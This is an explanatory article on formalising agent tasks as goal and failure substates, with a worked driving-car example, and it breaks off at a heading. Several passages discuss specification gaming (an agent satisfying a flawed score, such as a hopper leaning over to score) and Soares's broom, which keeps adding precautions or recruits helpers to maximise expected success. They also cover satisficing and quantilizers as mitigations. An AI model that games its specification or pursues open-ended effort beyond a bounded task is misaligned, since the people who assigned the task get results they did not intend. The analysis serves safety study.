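# Goals, sub-goals and constraints as substates of a world: how tasks for agents are formalised and where the formalism breaks down

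## Worlds, states and substates

In artificial intelligence, a task is work that someone assigns to a machine, most commonly by describing the condition the world should be in when the machine has finished. For a household robot that does the dishes, the goal is clean plates in the cupboard. One sub-goal is a sink full of hot water, and one constraint is that no plates get broken. Each of these describes the condition of only a small part of the kitchen. Researchers who formalise tasks want to know what such descriptions can express, and why a machine can satisfy one exactly without doing what its designer wanted.

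The approach dates from the late 1950s, when Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote the General Problem Solver. The program compared the current situation with the desired one, picked out a difference and searched for an operation that would reduce it. According to *Lifeworld Analysis*, Newell and Simon's phrase "task environment" came to mean the formal structure of the search space, with its choices and outcomes. In 1971 Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson gave the approach a logical form in STRIPS, a planning program for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. A state in STRIPS was a collection of facts, an action added some facts and deleted others, and a goal was a formula that had to be true. The formula could leave most facts open, so if the goal was to have a certain box in a certain room, the other boxes could be anywhere.

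These programs solved problems without a general account of what a task is. In *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory*, Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues (2016) compare this with aeronautics. An engineer can take the task of moving 300 passengers across the Atlantic within eight hours, turn it into requirements for an aircraft, then vary the wind speed and see what happens. AI researchers mostly pick tasks ad hoc and cannot say how one relates to another. The paper outlines a remedy, presented only as a start, with definitions precise enough to build on.

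### A world and its variables

The outline begins with a world, written as a tuple of five parts:

W = ⟨V, F, S₀, D, R⟩

V is the set of variables, one for each thing that can change or hold a value. D gives each variable a domain, the set of values it may take. S₀ is the initial state. F is the dynamics, in effect the world's laws of nature, and maps the state at time t to the state a short step δ later: S(t+δ) = F(S(t)). In practice it is easier to split F into several functions that each deal with a few variables. R is a set, possibly empty, of invariant relations, which are conditions that hold in every state the world can reach.

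In a closed world, the last two parts of the tuple are redundant because F and S₀ already determine which values and combinations can occur. Once something outside the world acts on it, F and S₀ no longer determine this, so the designer has to write down the limits.

Thórisson and colleagues illustrate the scheme with a car on a frictionless road. The car stands at position 2 with 10 units of fuel energy, and an agent drives it by setting the power, the rate at which the car burns fuel. The goal is to be beyond position 10 before time 5 with some energy left.

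| Variable | Initial value | Value after a step of length δ | Part in the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| time | 0 | time + δ | below 5 |
| energy | 10 | energy − δ · power | above 0 |
| position | 2 | max(0, position + δ · velocity) | above 10 |
| velocity | 0 | √(velocity² + 2δ · power / mass) | none |
| power | 0 | whatever the agent sets, from 0 to 10 | none |
| mass | 2 | unchanged | none |

The velocity rule follows from ordinary mechanics. A step at a given power burns δ · power units of fuel, all of which becomes kinetic energy, or half the mass times the square of the velocity. The car can speed up or coast but never slow down, because it has no brake, its power cannot be negative and the road has no friction. The update rules also let the remaining energy fall below zero, so a simulated car could keep burning fuel it does not have. The third clause of the goal excludes such runs, and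 a single check at the finish is enough because fuel is never replenished.

The designer chose the six variables that describe this world. For real errands like washing up or buying bread, the authors remark, V and F will be quite large, and there is no single right list. *Towards a Theory of Causally Grounded Tasks* (Belenchia, 2021), a master's thesis that develops the 2016 outline, treats the level of detail as part of the task. An electronic circuit can be described by its logic gates, its components or the chemistry inside them. Getting a certain output from the circuit is a different task at each level, because the variables and mechanisms are different. No goal or constraint can refer to anything the designer leaves out of V.

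### States and substates

A state assigns one value to every variable of the world, and it is valid if all the relations in R hold. The driving world has such a relation, although the paper does not list it. With a mass of 2, each unit of energy burnt adds one to the square of the velocity, so energy + velocity² stays at its initial value of 10. At velocity 3, the car must therefore have energy 1. A state with velocity 3 and energy 10 is invalid, even though each value is possible on its own.

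A substate assigns values, or ranges of values, to some of the variables. Thórisson and colleagues call it a partial state, and for real-valued variables they write it as a set of entries ⟨v, low, high⟩, each giving a variable and its lower and upper bounds. (In a one-sided condition such as position > 10, the upper bound is the top of the domain, or infinity.) They prefer it to the full state because people rarely care about the value of every variable, and because noisy sensors and hidden quantities would prevent them from knowing all the values precisely.

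It helps to picture a space with one axis for each variable. A full state is a point in that space. A substate is a region, and with ranges on some of the axes the region has the shape of a box:

region(g) = all valid states S in which every variable listed in g has a value within its range

The substate {position > 10} includes a car at position 11 with velocity 1 and energy 9. It also includes a car that used all its energy in the first second and coasted for another twenty minutes, to around position 4,000. Adding the condition time < 5 excludes the second car. Adding a condition generally shrinks the region described and never enlarges it. A variable that the description does not list may take any value consistent with the invariants, but these can still limit it. For example, the condition energy > 0 does not mention velocity, but together with the relation above it keeps velocity below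 √10, about 3.16.

The unlisted part of a world can be very large. In an example of Belenchia's, a light goes on when three switches are in the right combination. If those switches and the light are the whole world, the substate "light on" covers one valid state. If the wall also has 997 switches connected to nothing, the same goal covers 2⁹⁹⁷ states.

Current work often defines a goal directly as a region, without using boxes. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026), a theoretical paper on what an agent's competence implies about its model of the world, defines a goal as any set of states, g ⊆ S, where S is the set of all states. This definition is more general than a box. "Position below 3 or above 10" is a set of states that takes two boxes to cover, and a condition that relates two variables, such as position greater than velocity, may not break up into any finite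 number of boxes. The 2016 outline covers some of these cases by letting the designer join problems with "and", "or" and "not". In a world with finitely many states, such combinations can express any set of states, since each full state is itself a very small box. Unlike a bare set of states, a box also shows which variables the designer thought about.

### The agent and the three kinds of variable

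In this scheme, an agent consists of a controller, which is the AI system itself, and a body. The body is a pair of lists of variables in the world, B = ⟨V_S, V_A⟩. The controller can read the variables in V_S, its sensors, and write to those in V_A, its actuators. In the driving example, the agent reads position and writes power.

Thórisson and colleagues leave the controller out of the theory because they want to describe the task without describing the learner, so that two very different systems can face the same task. *Lifeworld Analysis* criticises Newell and Simon's earlier account for blurring agent and environment, since two agents with the same goals and surroundings but different senses and available actions would inhabit different task environments. The task theory keeps what is right in this observation by drawing the line between controller and body. Belenchia accepts that washing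 dishes by touch is a different task from washing them by sight, and that washing them with two robot arms is a different task from washing them with a swarm of thousands of nano-robots, and therefore makes the body part of the task. *A Survey on Complex Tasks for Goal-Directed Interactive Agents* (2024) uses the field's more usual notation. It defines a task instance as a partially observable Markov decision process (a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change states and a rule for what the agent observes) plus an initial state and a goal specification. This definition lists actions as a separate set, whereas the task theory treats them as changes to particular variables of the world.

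Belenchia labels variables by their role in the task. A manipulatable variable is one the controller can set, and an observable variable is one whose value the controller receives. A goal variable must lie in a certain range for the task to succeed, while the task fails if a negative goal variable lies in a certain range. All other variables, such as mass in the driving world, are factors.

In Belenchia's diagrams, where an arrow runs from each cause to its effect, an agent that can see a car's position observes a sensor reading, position′, rather than the variable position itself. An arrow runs from position to position′, and others may run into position′ from fog or a dirty lens. No arrow runs out of position′, on the simplifying assumption that measuring a thing does not disturb it. So the reading can change while the car stays where it is, and changing the reading alone does not move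 the car. If the sensor reads half a unit too high, a car at 9.7 yields a reading of 10.2, and the world is then inside the substate {position′ > 10} but outside {position > 10}.

The 2016 example ignores this by listing position itself as what the agent reads, which assumes a perfect sensor. *The 'Explanation Hypothesis' in General Self-Supervised Learning* (Thórisson, 2021) holds that comparing a goal with measurements of its variables is enough to determine whether the agent has completed the task. This is true only as far as the measurements are accurate, and their accuracy starts to matter in practice when someone rewards an agent for the reading.

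### Problems, tasks and two points of view

Thórisson and colleagues distinguish a problem from a task. A problem is defined without reference to whoever has to solve it. It consists of an initial state, one or more goal states (substates to reach) and any failure states (substates to avoid). A solution is a sequence of actions whose path through the state space reaches every goal state and no failure state. A problem is closed if someone knows a solution.

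A task is a problem assigned to an agent, together with how the agent is told about it. The designer can give the full description in advance, as in classical planning, give hints along the way, or only reward the agent as it reaches certain states. The same problem can therefore give rise to quite different tasks. For example, an agent given the goal "position above 10 before time 5" can plan for it, while an agent that gets only rewards has to find out by trial that there is a goal at all.

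Belenchia expands the definition into a tuple with separate elements for the permissible initial states, the top-level goals, any sub-goals the designer supplies, the constraints, the body, and the permitted start and stop times. The last element, I, is not defined in the glossary but presumably stands for the instructions.

The wording in this line of work has changed somewhat, but the core ideas have remained. Thórisson's 2021 paper treats constraints as negative goals. Talevi (2023), in *Meaning Generation in Autonomous Grounded Systems*, describes the target of a task as a set of variables that take values within particular ranges, and defines positive and negative goals in the same way. Goals and constraints are thus both regions of the state space, and differ only in whether the agent should enter or avoid them. A limit on the use of a resource also fits this pattern if the resource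 is one of the variables. The 2021 version of the world tuple makes the minor change of listing time as a separate item and omitting the domains. A more significant change is that it defines a goal as "a compact specification of a set of states and procedures". A region of states cannot represent a procedure, because a procedure specifies the route and two routes can end in the same state.

Belenchia writes that the designer of a task knows everything about it, having laid down the variables, mechanisms and goals "just like a divinity". The agent has only its observables, and what it learns from them may be wrong. In the light example, the designer knows which three switches matter and that eight tries will always be enough, but an agent facing a wall of a thousand switches first has to discover that 997 of them do nothing. The driving task is a less obvious example. The agent has no sensors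 for time and energy, two of the three goal variables, so it has to keep track of them from the steps that have passed and the power it has used.

### The assigned task and the intended task

This formalism treats the designer as omniscient, so whatever the designer specifies counts as fact and the specification cannot be mistaken about what the designer wanted. Belenchia says the designer must make sure that the definition fits the real world, but the formalism has no symbol for a definition that does not fit. Describing that failure requires distinguishing the assigned task, meaning the goals and constraints as someone has written, tested or rewarded them, from the intended task, which is what the designer wanted, written down or not.

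The 2016 paper supplies a way to do it, in its test of success: an agent has performed a task once the world's history contains a path that solves the problem. A history is the sequence of states and actions that actually occurs. The test therefore sorts all possible histories into those that pass and those that do not, and one can ask the designer to sort the same histories by hand. This gives two sets:

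H(assigned) = the histories that the assigned task accepts

H(intended) = the histories that the designer would accept, having seen them in full

The designer has specified the task correctly if it accepts exactly the histories the designer would accept. A specification can be wrong by accepting histories the designer would reject or by excluding ones the designer would accept. Most specifications of any size probably do some of both.

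Suppose the designer of the driving task wants the car to cross the line at a velocity below 2 because it will carry passengers, but the goal does not specify velocity. An agent that burns nine units of fuel at full power crosses after about three seconds at velocity 3, with one unit left, and this is a success under the assigned task. Suppose also that the designer chose the deadline of 5 only because it was a round number. A car that rolls gently over the line at 5.1 with most of its fuel left fails the task, though the designer would not have minded.

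A very small mistake can make a formal task accept histories its designer would reject. Belenchia's thesis models cart-pole, a standard exercise in which a controller pushes a cart left and right to keep a hinged pole upright. The usual version lets the pole lean up to 12 degrees. The thesis has 12 radians, which is nearly two full turns, and its own equation keeps the angle between −π and π, so no angle can violate the condition. A reader sees at once what Belenchia meant, but a program that checks the condition as written would accept a pole that has fallen flat. When an agent satisfies its assigned task with a history the designer would reject, researchers call it specification gaming, although here the agent need not do anything clever.

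Wrongly accepted histories are usually the worse problem, because they count as successes and nobody has a reason to look at them. A wrongly rejected history is recorded as a failure, which someone may investigate. The obvious way to exclude wrongly accepted histories is to add a clause, but every added clause shrinks the set of accepted histories and may exclude good ones too. For example, a designer who adds "velocity below 2" also fails the car that crosses at 2.05. Removing a clause enlarges the set and may let in bad histories. No clause about the finish can make success depend on what happens afterwards. Once a history contains a solving path, every continuation of it contains that path too, so nothing the car does after crossing the line can turn the success into a failure.

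The two sets have their own weakness, because a history records only the variables in V. If there is a dog on the road but the world has no variable for it, a run that hits the dog and a run that misses it can have the same history, and the designer cannot say whether to accept that history. The designer has to add a variable for the dog to the world, because rewriting the goal cannot separate the two runs.

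## Goals as substates to reach and hold

Regions make the definition of a solution exact. Actions that lead the world along a path of states S₀, S₁, S₂ and so on solve a problem with goals g₁ to gₙ and failure states f₁ to fₘ if

- for every goal gᵢ, some state on the path lies in region(gᵢ), and
- for every failure state fⱼ, no state on the path lies in region(fⱼ).

One goal with three conditions differs from three goals with one condition each, because the path may reach separate goals at different moments. In the driving task, the goal is the single substate {position > 10, time < 5, energy > 0}, and a car reaches it only when all three conditions hold at the same time. If the designer splits it into three goals, the initial state, with time 0 and energy 10, already reaches two of them. The car then solves the problem once it passes position 10, even if that happens after time 5 and with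 no energy left.

### Achievement, maintenance and transient goals

The usual classification sorts goals by when their condition has to hold. *Initial States and Goals*, in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, distinguishes these kinds, among others:

| Kind of goal | Where on the path the condition holds | Washing-up example |
|---|---|---|
| achievement | in the final state | clean plates in the cupboard |
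| maintenance | in every state | no broken plates |
| transient | in at least one state | a sink full of hot water, which the robot later empties |

The names for types of goal are not standard. *Goals in Agent Systems* (van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff, 2008), which reviews the goal types in agent programming languages, uses "achievement" for a condition that must hold eventually, which the textbook would call transient. The paper writes such goals in temporal logic, where ◇φ means that φ holds at some point and □φ means that it always holds. The same notation can express a goal to maintain φ until another condition ψ comes true, or a goal to restore φ each time it fails, written □(¬φ → ◇φ). This last formula sets no limit on the repair time, so a heating system that leaves a house cold all winter and warms it in May satisfies it, provided that the system always warms the house again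 eventually.

Thórisson and colleagues argue that achievement and maintenance are really one kind of goal. In a physical world, nothing can be in a state for zero time, and an agent has to hold a goal state at least long enough for someone to detect it. A car that passes through {5 < position < 6} at velocity 3 is inside that substate for a third of a second, and a sensor that takes a reading every half second may miss it altogether. An achievement goal is therefore a goal that the agent holds briefly, compared with the time the whole task takes, and a maintenance goal is one that it holds for longer. The argument suggests a single template with four parts, ⟨g, a, b, d⟩:

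there is a moment s between a and b such that the world is in region(g) from s until s + d

When d is small, this is an achievement goal with deadline b. When a and b are both 0 and d is the length of the run, it is a maintenance goal. The instruction "be in the range from time 5 to time 10" has a = b = 5 and d = 5, so the agent has five seconds to get there.

The template also reveals a weakness in the driving task. Time is one of the goal's variables, so the car leaves the goal substate when the clock reaches 5 seconds, wherever the car is. A car that crosses the line at 2.97 seconds can hold the goal for at most 2.03 seconds. A designer who wants the car to stay beyond the line for ten seconds has to remove time from the substate and use it as the bound b.

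The argument seems right for any finite d, but it fails for a goal that the agent should hold for ever, such as keeping a reactor below a certain temperature. The 2016 definition of success requires the history to contain a solving path, and no finite history contains an endless path. The reactor's controller can therefore fail at a definite moment but can never succeed. If an agent has no deadline for reaching a state, it can succeed at a definite moment but can never be said to have failed.

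Thórisson and colleagues avoid both cases by requiring every realistic task to have a deadline. The reactor's owner could ask for safe temperatures over the next 24 hours and renew the task every day. But then a controller that leaves the reactor certain to overheat at the 25th hour has performed its task perfectly. The owner could instead make overheating a failure state, which covers every moment. But a problem with failure states and no goals is solved before the agent does anything, because the starting state is already a path that avoids every failure state.

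### Solving the driving task

The square of the car's velocity equals the energy it has burnt, and at full power the car burns 10 units a second. If the steps are very short, its velocity after t seconds is √(10t) and the distance it has covered is ⅔ · √10 · t^1.5.

1. After 1 second the energy is gone. The car has covered 2.108 units and is at position 4.108, with velocity √10, or about 3.162.
2. The agent cuts the power, and the car coasts. The remaining 5.892 units take 1.863 seconds.
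3. The car passes position 10 at 2.863 seconds.

Thórisson and colleagues give this as the fastest way to solve the task. Strictly speaking it is not a solution, because the goal asks for energy above 0 and the tank is empty. A car that keeps a little fuel back does solve it. If the car burns E units at full power and then coasts, it passes position 10 at

t = 8/√E + E/30

With E = 9 it crosses at 2.967 seconds, with E = 9.9 at 2.873, and with E = 9.99 at 2.864. All of these runs are solutions, but the task has no fastest solution because a slightly faster one always exists. The times approach a limit of 2.863 seconds that no solution reaches. This doesn't matter to a designer who asks only for *some* solution, but no run can complete the task if it asks for the fastest.

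The paper's other run saves energy but misses the deadline. At a constant power of 0.15, the car takes 9.865 seconds, nearly twice the deadline of 5, and uses 1.48 joules, leaving 8.52. This run solves the task only if the designer relaxes the deadline. It also uses more energy than necessary. A short burst at full power followed by coasting covers the same distance in the same time using about 0.66 joules, because the car then travels at its final speed almost from the start. To cross before time 5, the car needs at least 2.65 joules.

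### A goal that no run can reach

Thórisson and colleagues suggest making the task harder by also requiring the velocity to become 0, so that the car has to stop beyond the line. No agent can do this in their world, because the car never slows down and its velocity is already above zero once it has left position 2.

The goal's definition alone does not show that it is unreachable. The state with position 11, velocity 0 and energy 10 has a permitted value for every variable and satisfies energy + velocity² = 10. The goal is well defined and its region contains states, but no path from the initial state leads to any of them. Whether an agent can reach a goal depends on the dynamics, the starting point and the actuators as well as on the goal.

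Allowing some error does not help much. The definitions use approximate equality because real measurements are never exact, so the designer might accept any velocity below 0.1. The car could then cross the line after about 80 seconds, long past the deadline. A car that crosses before time 5 has a velocity of at least 1.63, which is too fast to count as stopped. Making "velocity 0" a separate goal does not help either, because the car starts at rest and has therefore already reached it. The paper's suggested extra goal of driving back to the start has the same problem, unless the designer can also specify the order of the goals. The remedy is to change the world by giving the car a brake or the road some friction.

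An agent with a full description of this world could prove that the goal is out of reach, but one that learns only from rewards can't tell from a long series of failures whether the goal is impossible or merely difficult. In the agent architectures that van Riemsdijk and colleagues describe, an agent may drop a goal that it judges, perhaps wrongly, to be impossible.

### Degrees of success

So far a run either succeeds or fails. Designers often want to rank successes, and Thórisson and colleagues give two ways to do so. A designer can attach a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, or assign several pass-or-fail tasks at once, with the further goal of performing as many as possible. For example, if reaching a state before time 2 is good and reaching it sooner is better, the designer can add a second task that requires reaching the same state before time 1.

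For example, suppose the designer of the driving task cares about both speed and fuel, and sets five tasks: cross the line in under 5 seconds, in under 4 seconds, in under 3 seconds, in under 5 seconds with more than 4 units of energy left, and in under 5 seconds with more than 7 units left.

| Fuel burnt at full power | Time of crossing | Energy left | Deadlines met | Energy levels met | Score |
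|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 | 4.96 | 7.3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4.4 | 3.96 | 5.6 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 8.8 | 2.99 | 1.2 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

All three runs score 3, and no run can score more. If the designer adds a deadline of 3.2 seconds, the fast run scores 4 and beats every slower one. The choice of thresholds therefore sets how much fuel a second is worth, possibly without the designer having thought about it. A utility function requires the same decision but makes it explicit. It can also give any two runs different scores, whereas a finite list of tasks gives crossings at 2.95 and 2.96 seconds the same score unless a threshold falls between them.

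The textbook also lists resource goals, where the agent tries to use as little of something as possible. A resource goal has no threshold, so it does not describe a region of states. It may also have no best solution. Without a deadline, the car can cross the frictionless road on any amount of fuel above zero, so it could always use less by taking longer.

### Other definitions of a goal

In *A Survey on Complex Tasks for Goal-Directed Interactive Agents*, a goal specification identifies either a set of world states or, when the task is to answer a question, a set of actions from which the agent must take one. The task theory can also treat an answer as a state by adding a variable for the text the agent has submitted. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues instead define the goal of finding out whether φ is true as coming to believe either φ or not-φ. Their formula does not require the belief to be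 correct, so an agent can satisfy it by guessing and believing its guess.

The survey also separates tasks by whether the environment or the agent determines when the task is finished. Some environments end the task as soon as the world enters a goal state. Most require the agent to signal that it is done, which is harder because the agent has to recognise success from its observations.

Control engineers have long included time in the definition of a goal. *The Holon System* (Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel, 2022) quotes a 2006 definition by Michel Ingham and colleagues, in which a goal is "a constraint on the value history of a state variable over a time interval." A spacecraft's operators might require a battery to warm up to between 10 and 20 degrees within 15 minutes, and then to stay in that range for the next ten minutes. Both requirements are goals of the same form, so the definition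 covers both reaching a state and holding it in the same way. However, it constrains one variable at a time, so the driving task would need three constraints over a shared interval. Steunebrink and colleagues consider their own goal language more general because it can also express hierarchies of relations, including relations the system has constructed itself.

Van Riemsdijk and colleagues define a goal as a representation of the courses of events that an agent prefers and has chosen to put effort into bringing about. This definition covers actions and their order as well as states. It also places the goal inside the agent, whereas in the task theory the goal belongs to whoever assigned the task. None of these definitions specifies how much effort the agent should put into ensuring success.

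### The cauldron that is never full enough

In Disney's *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse enchants a broomstick to fill a cauldron with water, and it keeps pouring until the workshop floods. Soares (2017), in the talk *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, uses the scene to show how a modest goal can become an open-ended one. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* considers a version with a deadline, in which the broom scores 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by 1 pm, and 0 otherwise.

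Although the task covers a single cauldron, has a deadline and gives no extra score for extra water, a broom that maximises its *expected* score always has a reason to do more. The expected score is the probability that the cauldron is full, and a careful reasoner never puts that probability at exactly 1, because the camera may be faulty or the cauldron may have a slow leak. Suppose the broom is 99.9% sure after filling the cauldron, and each extra precaution removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. The expected score then rises from 0.999 to 0.9999, then to 0.99999, and so on. The gains shrink quickly but never reach zero, and effort doesn't lower the score.

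The goal substate, a full cauldron, is the same throughout. If a pass-or-fail test checked what actually happened, the broom would be finished as soon as the cauldron was full. The work becomes endless because the broom has only indirect evidence of the water level, and its score rises with its certainty that the cauldron is full.

The argument assumes that the agent maximises an expected score and that some further action always raises the probability. The first assumption does not hold for a classical planner, which stops when it has carried out its plan, or for the agents that van Riemsdijk and colleagues describe, which can drop a goal once they consider it achieved. The second can fail because another bucket might tip the cauldron over, and because an agent with finitely many actions has a best one, after which there is nothing to gain. Neither objection to the second assumption is very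 reassuring about a capable maximiser, because its best action may be to check the cauldron with a dipstick or to do something far more elaborate, and nothing in the score favours the dipstick.

Arbital uses the word "task" more narrowly than the task theory does, to mean a goal that an agent can satisfy as fully as possible by working on a bounded part of space, for a limited time and with limited effort. Making as many paperclips as possible is not a task in this sense, because more effort always yields more paperclips. Filling the cauldron is not one either if the broom maximises its expected score, even though the goal is bounded in space and time. Whether a goal is a task therefore depends on the agent's decision rule as well as on the goal. The limits must also hold inside the agent because, as both Arbital and Soares point out, an agent with a bounded goal may still contain a part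 that tries to improve something, such as its use of memory, as far as it can.

### Deadlines, satisficing and quantilizers

The broom's 1 pm deadline limits only when the water has to be in the cauldron, not what the broom does beforehand to make sure of it or what happens afterwards. If the broom has recruited a hundred other brooms by then, the score is the same whether they stop or carry on.

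Satisficing, Herbert Simon's word for settling on an option that is good enough, changes the decision rule instead. The broom accepts any plan whose expected score is at least 0.95, carries it out and stops. Arbital describes this as a task in its narrow sense, since the rule does not rank plans in an endless series of improvements. But the rule only sets a minimum, so a plan that floods the workshop and succeeds with probability 0.99999999 is also acceptable. Building a second machine that maximises is probably acceptable too, because a maximiser is very likely to fill the cauldron. Arbital's *Mild optimization* describes satisficing as reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable, meaning that a satisficer accepts keeping its own decision rule but may also accept switching to a maximiser's. The threshold can also rule out every plan, as it would here if the best available plan had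 an expected score of only 0.93.

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer to deal with the plans that satisficing allows. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer needs a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one. A q-quantilizer ranks the actions by expected score, keeps the top fraction q of the base distribution and picks one of these actions at random, in proportion to their base probabilities. With q = 1, it imitates the base distribution. As q approaches 0, it comes to choose the highest-scoring action in the base distribution.

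Suppose that people who are told to fill a cauldron behave as follows:

| Action | Share of people | Probability that the cauldron is full |
|---|---|---|
| carry a few buckets and leave | 50% | 0.60 |
| fill it to the line | 40% | 0.97 |
| fill it and check with a dipstick | 9.9% | 0.995 |
| flood the workshop | 0.1% | 0.9999 |

A flood does 1,000 units of damage, which the score does not include. A 0.1-quantilizer picks at random from the top 10% by score, which consists of the people who flood the workshop and the people who use a dipstick. Flooders make up 1% of that group, so the quantilizer floods the workshop with probability 1%.

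| Decision rule | Chance of a flood | Chance of a full cauldron | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| imitate people | 0.1% | 0.788 | 1 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 1% | 0.9950 | 10 |
| 0.01-quantilizer | 10% | 0.9955 | 100 |
| maximise | 100% | 0.9999 | 1,000 |
| satisfice at 0.95 | anything from 0 to 100% | 0.97 to 0.9999 | 0 to 1,000 |

The 0.1-quantilizer provides most of the benefit. Moving from 0.1 to 0.01 adds only 0.0005 to the chance of success and multiplies the expected damage by ten.

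A q-quantilizer takes any action at most 1/q times as often as the base distribution does, so its expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, for any measure of harm that is never negative. This bound holds even for harms the designer left out of the score. It also limits the risk that the quantilizer builds a maximiser to do its work. If people almost never build one, a 0.1-quantilizer based on their behaviour does so at most ten times as often as they do.

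The guarantee is only as good as the base distribution. If that distribution includes a small chance of catastrophe, making it ten times larger may be unacceptable, even though a tenfold increase in a minor harm may be tolerable. The quantilizer also never chooses an action outside the base distribution, so it cannot find an excellent method that no person would ever try. Repeated choices weaken the bound further, and MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If a disaster takes three rare steps and the agent quantilizes each choice separately with q = 0.1, the disaster can become 1,000 times as likely as under the base distribution.

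In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) works out when the guarantee applies and tests the method. He splits the designer's true objective into an explicit part, which the agent receives, and an implicit part, which it does not. Quantilizing gives the best worst-case guarantee if the implicit part has an upper limit, so that an action may be much worse than its score but not much better. If the implicit part has only a lower limit, either imitation or maximisation has the better guarantee. If it has no limits, only imitation has a guarantee.

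The tests used three simple simulations with deliberately poor scores. In one, the designer wanted a simulated hopper to stay up and move forward, but the score measured how far it leaned forward, and an agent trained to maximise the score leaned over and fell. The quantilizers learned from the higher-scoring part of a collection of human attempts, and they beat the maximising agent on the true objective in all three simulations. On the hopper, a 0.01-quantilizer also did much better than an agent that imitated all the attempts regardless of score, although the theory gives no guarantee there. The guarantee does apply to the pinball simulation, where the score did not account for a trick for trapping the ball, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitating agent there and in the third simulation, of a car in a valley.

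## Constraints as substates to avoid

A quantilizer limits the chance of a flooded workshop without anyone having to specify floods. A designer who has thought of the flood can forbid it by adding a constraint to the task. Researchers use "constraint" for several different things, only some of which an agent can break.

### Laws, bodies and rules

No agent can break the laws of its world, which are the dynamics F and the invariant relations R, such as the relation between the car's velocity and its remaining energy.

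The limits of an agent's body may not apply to other agents. The car's power stays between 0 and 10 because its actuator accepts no other values, but a car with a bigger engine could cross the line sooner. These limits can also change during a task. In one of Belenchia's examples, an obstacle blocks a robotic leg, so the leg cannot carry out commands that it could a moment earlier.

The assigner's own limits, such as "no broken plates", work differently. The robot can drop a plate, so a history in which it does is still part of the world, but under the constraint that history is a failure.

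A designer can sometimes build a rule into the agent's body. To keep the car's power at or below 5, the designer can tell the agent never to exceed 5, which it might disobey, or fit an actuator that accepts only values from 0 to 5, which makes a violation impossible. Building in the rule works only for quantities that the agent sets directly. For example, no setting of a robot's motors guarantees that the plates stay whole.

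Confusing a law with a rule also causes problems. The driving world has no law against negative fuel, so the clause "energy above 0" has to prevent it. If the designer deletes that clause because fuel no longer matters, an agent trained in the simulation may learn to drive on negative fuel, and its plan will not work on a real road.

### Failure states and their complements

If a rule concerns states, the assigner can write it as a failure state f, and the agent's path must then stay out of region(f). The assigner can also write the rule as a maintenance goal on the complement, which is the set of all valid states outside region(f). The two versions accept the same paths as long as they cover the same period.

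A constraint can be written as a safe region to stay in or a failure region to avoid, and one is often much easier to write than the other. In cart-pole, the cart must stay within 2.4 units of its starting point and the pole within 12 degrees of vertical. The safe region is a single box, but the failure region takes four, because the cart can go too far, and the pole can lean too far, in either direction. If a car must not go fast near the finish line, the failure region {position > 8, velocity > 2} is a single box, while the safe region, "position at most 8 or velocity at most 2", takes two. Writing "and" instead of "or" there would forbid the car to reach the line.

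A failure state and a maintenance goal can cover different stretches of time. A failure state constrains the agent only until it has reached its goals, because nothing that happens later can undo a success. If a robot puts the last plate in the cupboard and then breaks three plates by slamming the door, it has still completed its task. A maintenance goal has its own duration, so the designer can require the plates to stay whole for another hour.

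With either version, a sensor that takes readings at intervals can miss a brief violation, and the run then counts as a success. The sensor can miss a brief visit to a goal in the same way.

### Limits on actions and intentions

The task theory represents actions as changes to variables, so some limits on actions are easy to write as failure states. For example, "Never use more than 5 units of power" becomes {power > 5}. Rules about the order of actions are harder to write this way. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (Huang, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example that whoever moves the red block must move the yellow block immediately afterwards. The positions of the blocks don't show which one moved last, so the designer has to add a variable that records it.

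Rewriting a rule about actions as a rule about states can also change its meaning. If "do not stack block 1 on block 2" becomes "block 1 is never on block 2", and block 1 starts on block 2, the agent has broken the new rule before it does anything.

Huang and colleagues offer a proof that every constraint changes the initial state, changes the goal or is a "state constraint", meaning a rule that removes some of the *sequences* of states that valid plans can produce. Failure states cannot express all such rules. For example, "visit the kitchen before the bedroom" removes some sequences without forbidding any single state. The proof assumes that a rule which excludes some plans must exclude some sequences of states. This holds for their stacks of blocks, where different moves lead to different arrangements, but it fails for a robot that can open a door with a key or a crowbar in a world with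 no variable for damage, because banning the crowbar leaves every sequence of states possible.

Rules about intentions are even harder, because the task theory leaves the controller out of the world. Suppose one agent accelerates hard to meet the deadline and another does so to frighten its passenger. If they set the same power at the same moments, their histories are identical, and no failure state can distinguish them. The designer could record what each agent's sensors showed before it acted, but this would only be evidence of the agent's intention.

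### Budgets

A budget limits a total, and a single state doesn't include that total unless one of its variables tracks it. In the driving world, that variable is energy. If the world had no energy variable, the designer could add one called *spent*, which starts at 0 and grows by δ · power at each step, and make {spent ≥ 10} a failure state.

Thórisson and colleagues argue that leaving time or energy out of a task amounts to assuming an infinite supply of it, since every action, perception and deliberation uses some of both. Belenchia deducts energy from the agent's supply whenever it sets an actuator, and suggests that the designer can also deduct energy for each observation and for keeping the body running. If keeping the body running uses energy, an agent cannot stay safe by doing nothing, because waiting also drains its supply.

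The fastest run in the 2016 paper empties the tank, which breaks its energy budget by the smallest possible margin. Cutting the power after 0.99 seconds instead of 1 keeps the run within budget and delays the crossing by only a hundredth of a second. But the agent has no fuel gauge, and if it cuts the power a hundredth of a second late, the tank is empty again. An agent whose timing may be off by almost 0.05 seconds should aim to cut the power at 0.95 seconds. It then crosses at 2.912 seconds, so the safety margin delays the crossing by about a twentieth of a second.

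The paper makes the energy condition part of the goal, so it applies only on arrival, whereas a failure state {energy ≤ 0} applies throughout the run. The difference matters if the car can refuel. With a filling station at position 7, a car could burn all its fuel in the first second, coast to the station and fill up. It may then satisfy the goal even though it has entered the failure state.

### Expected costs

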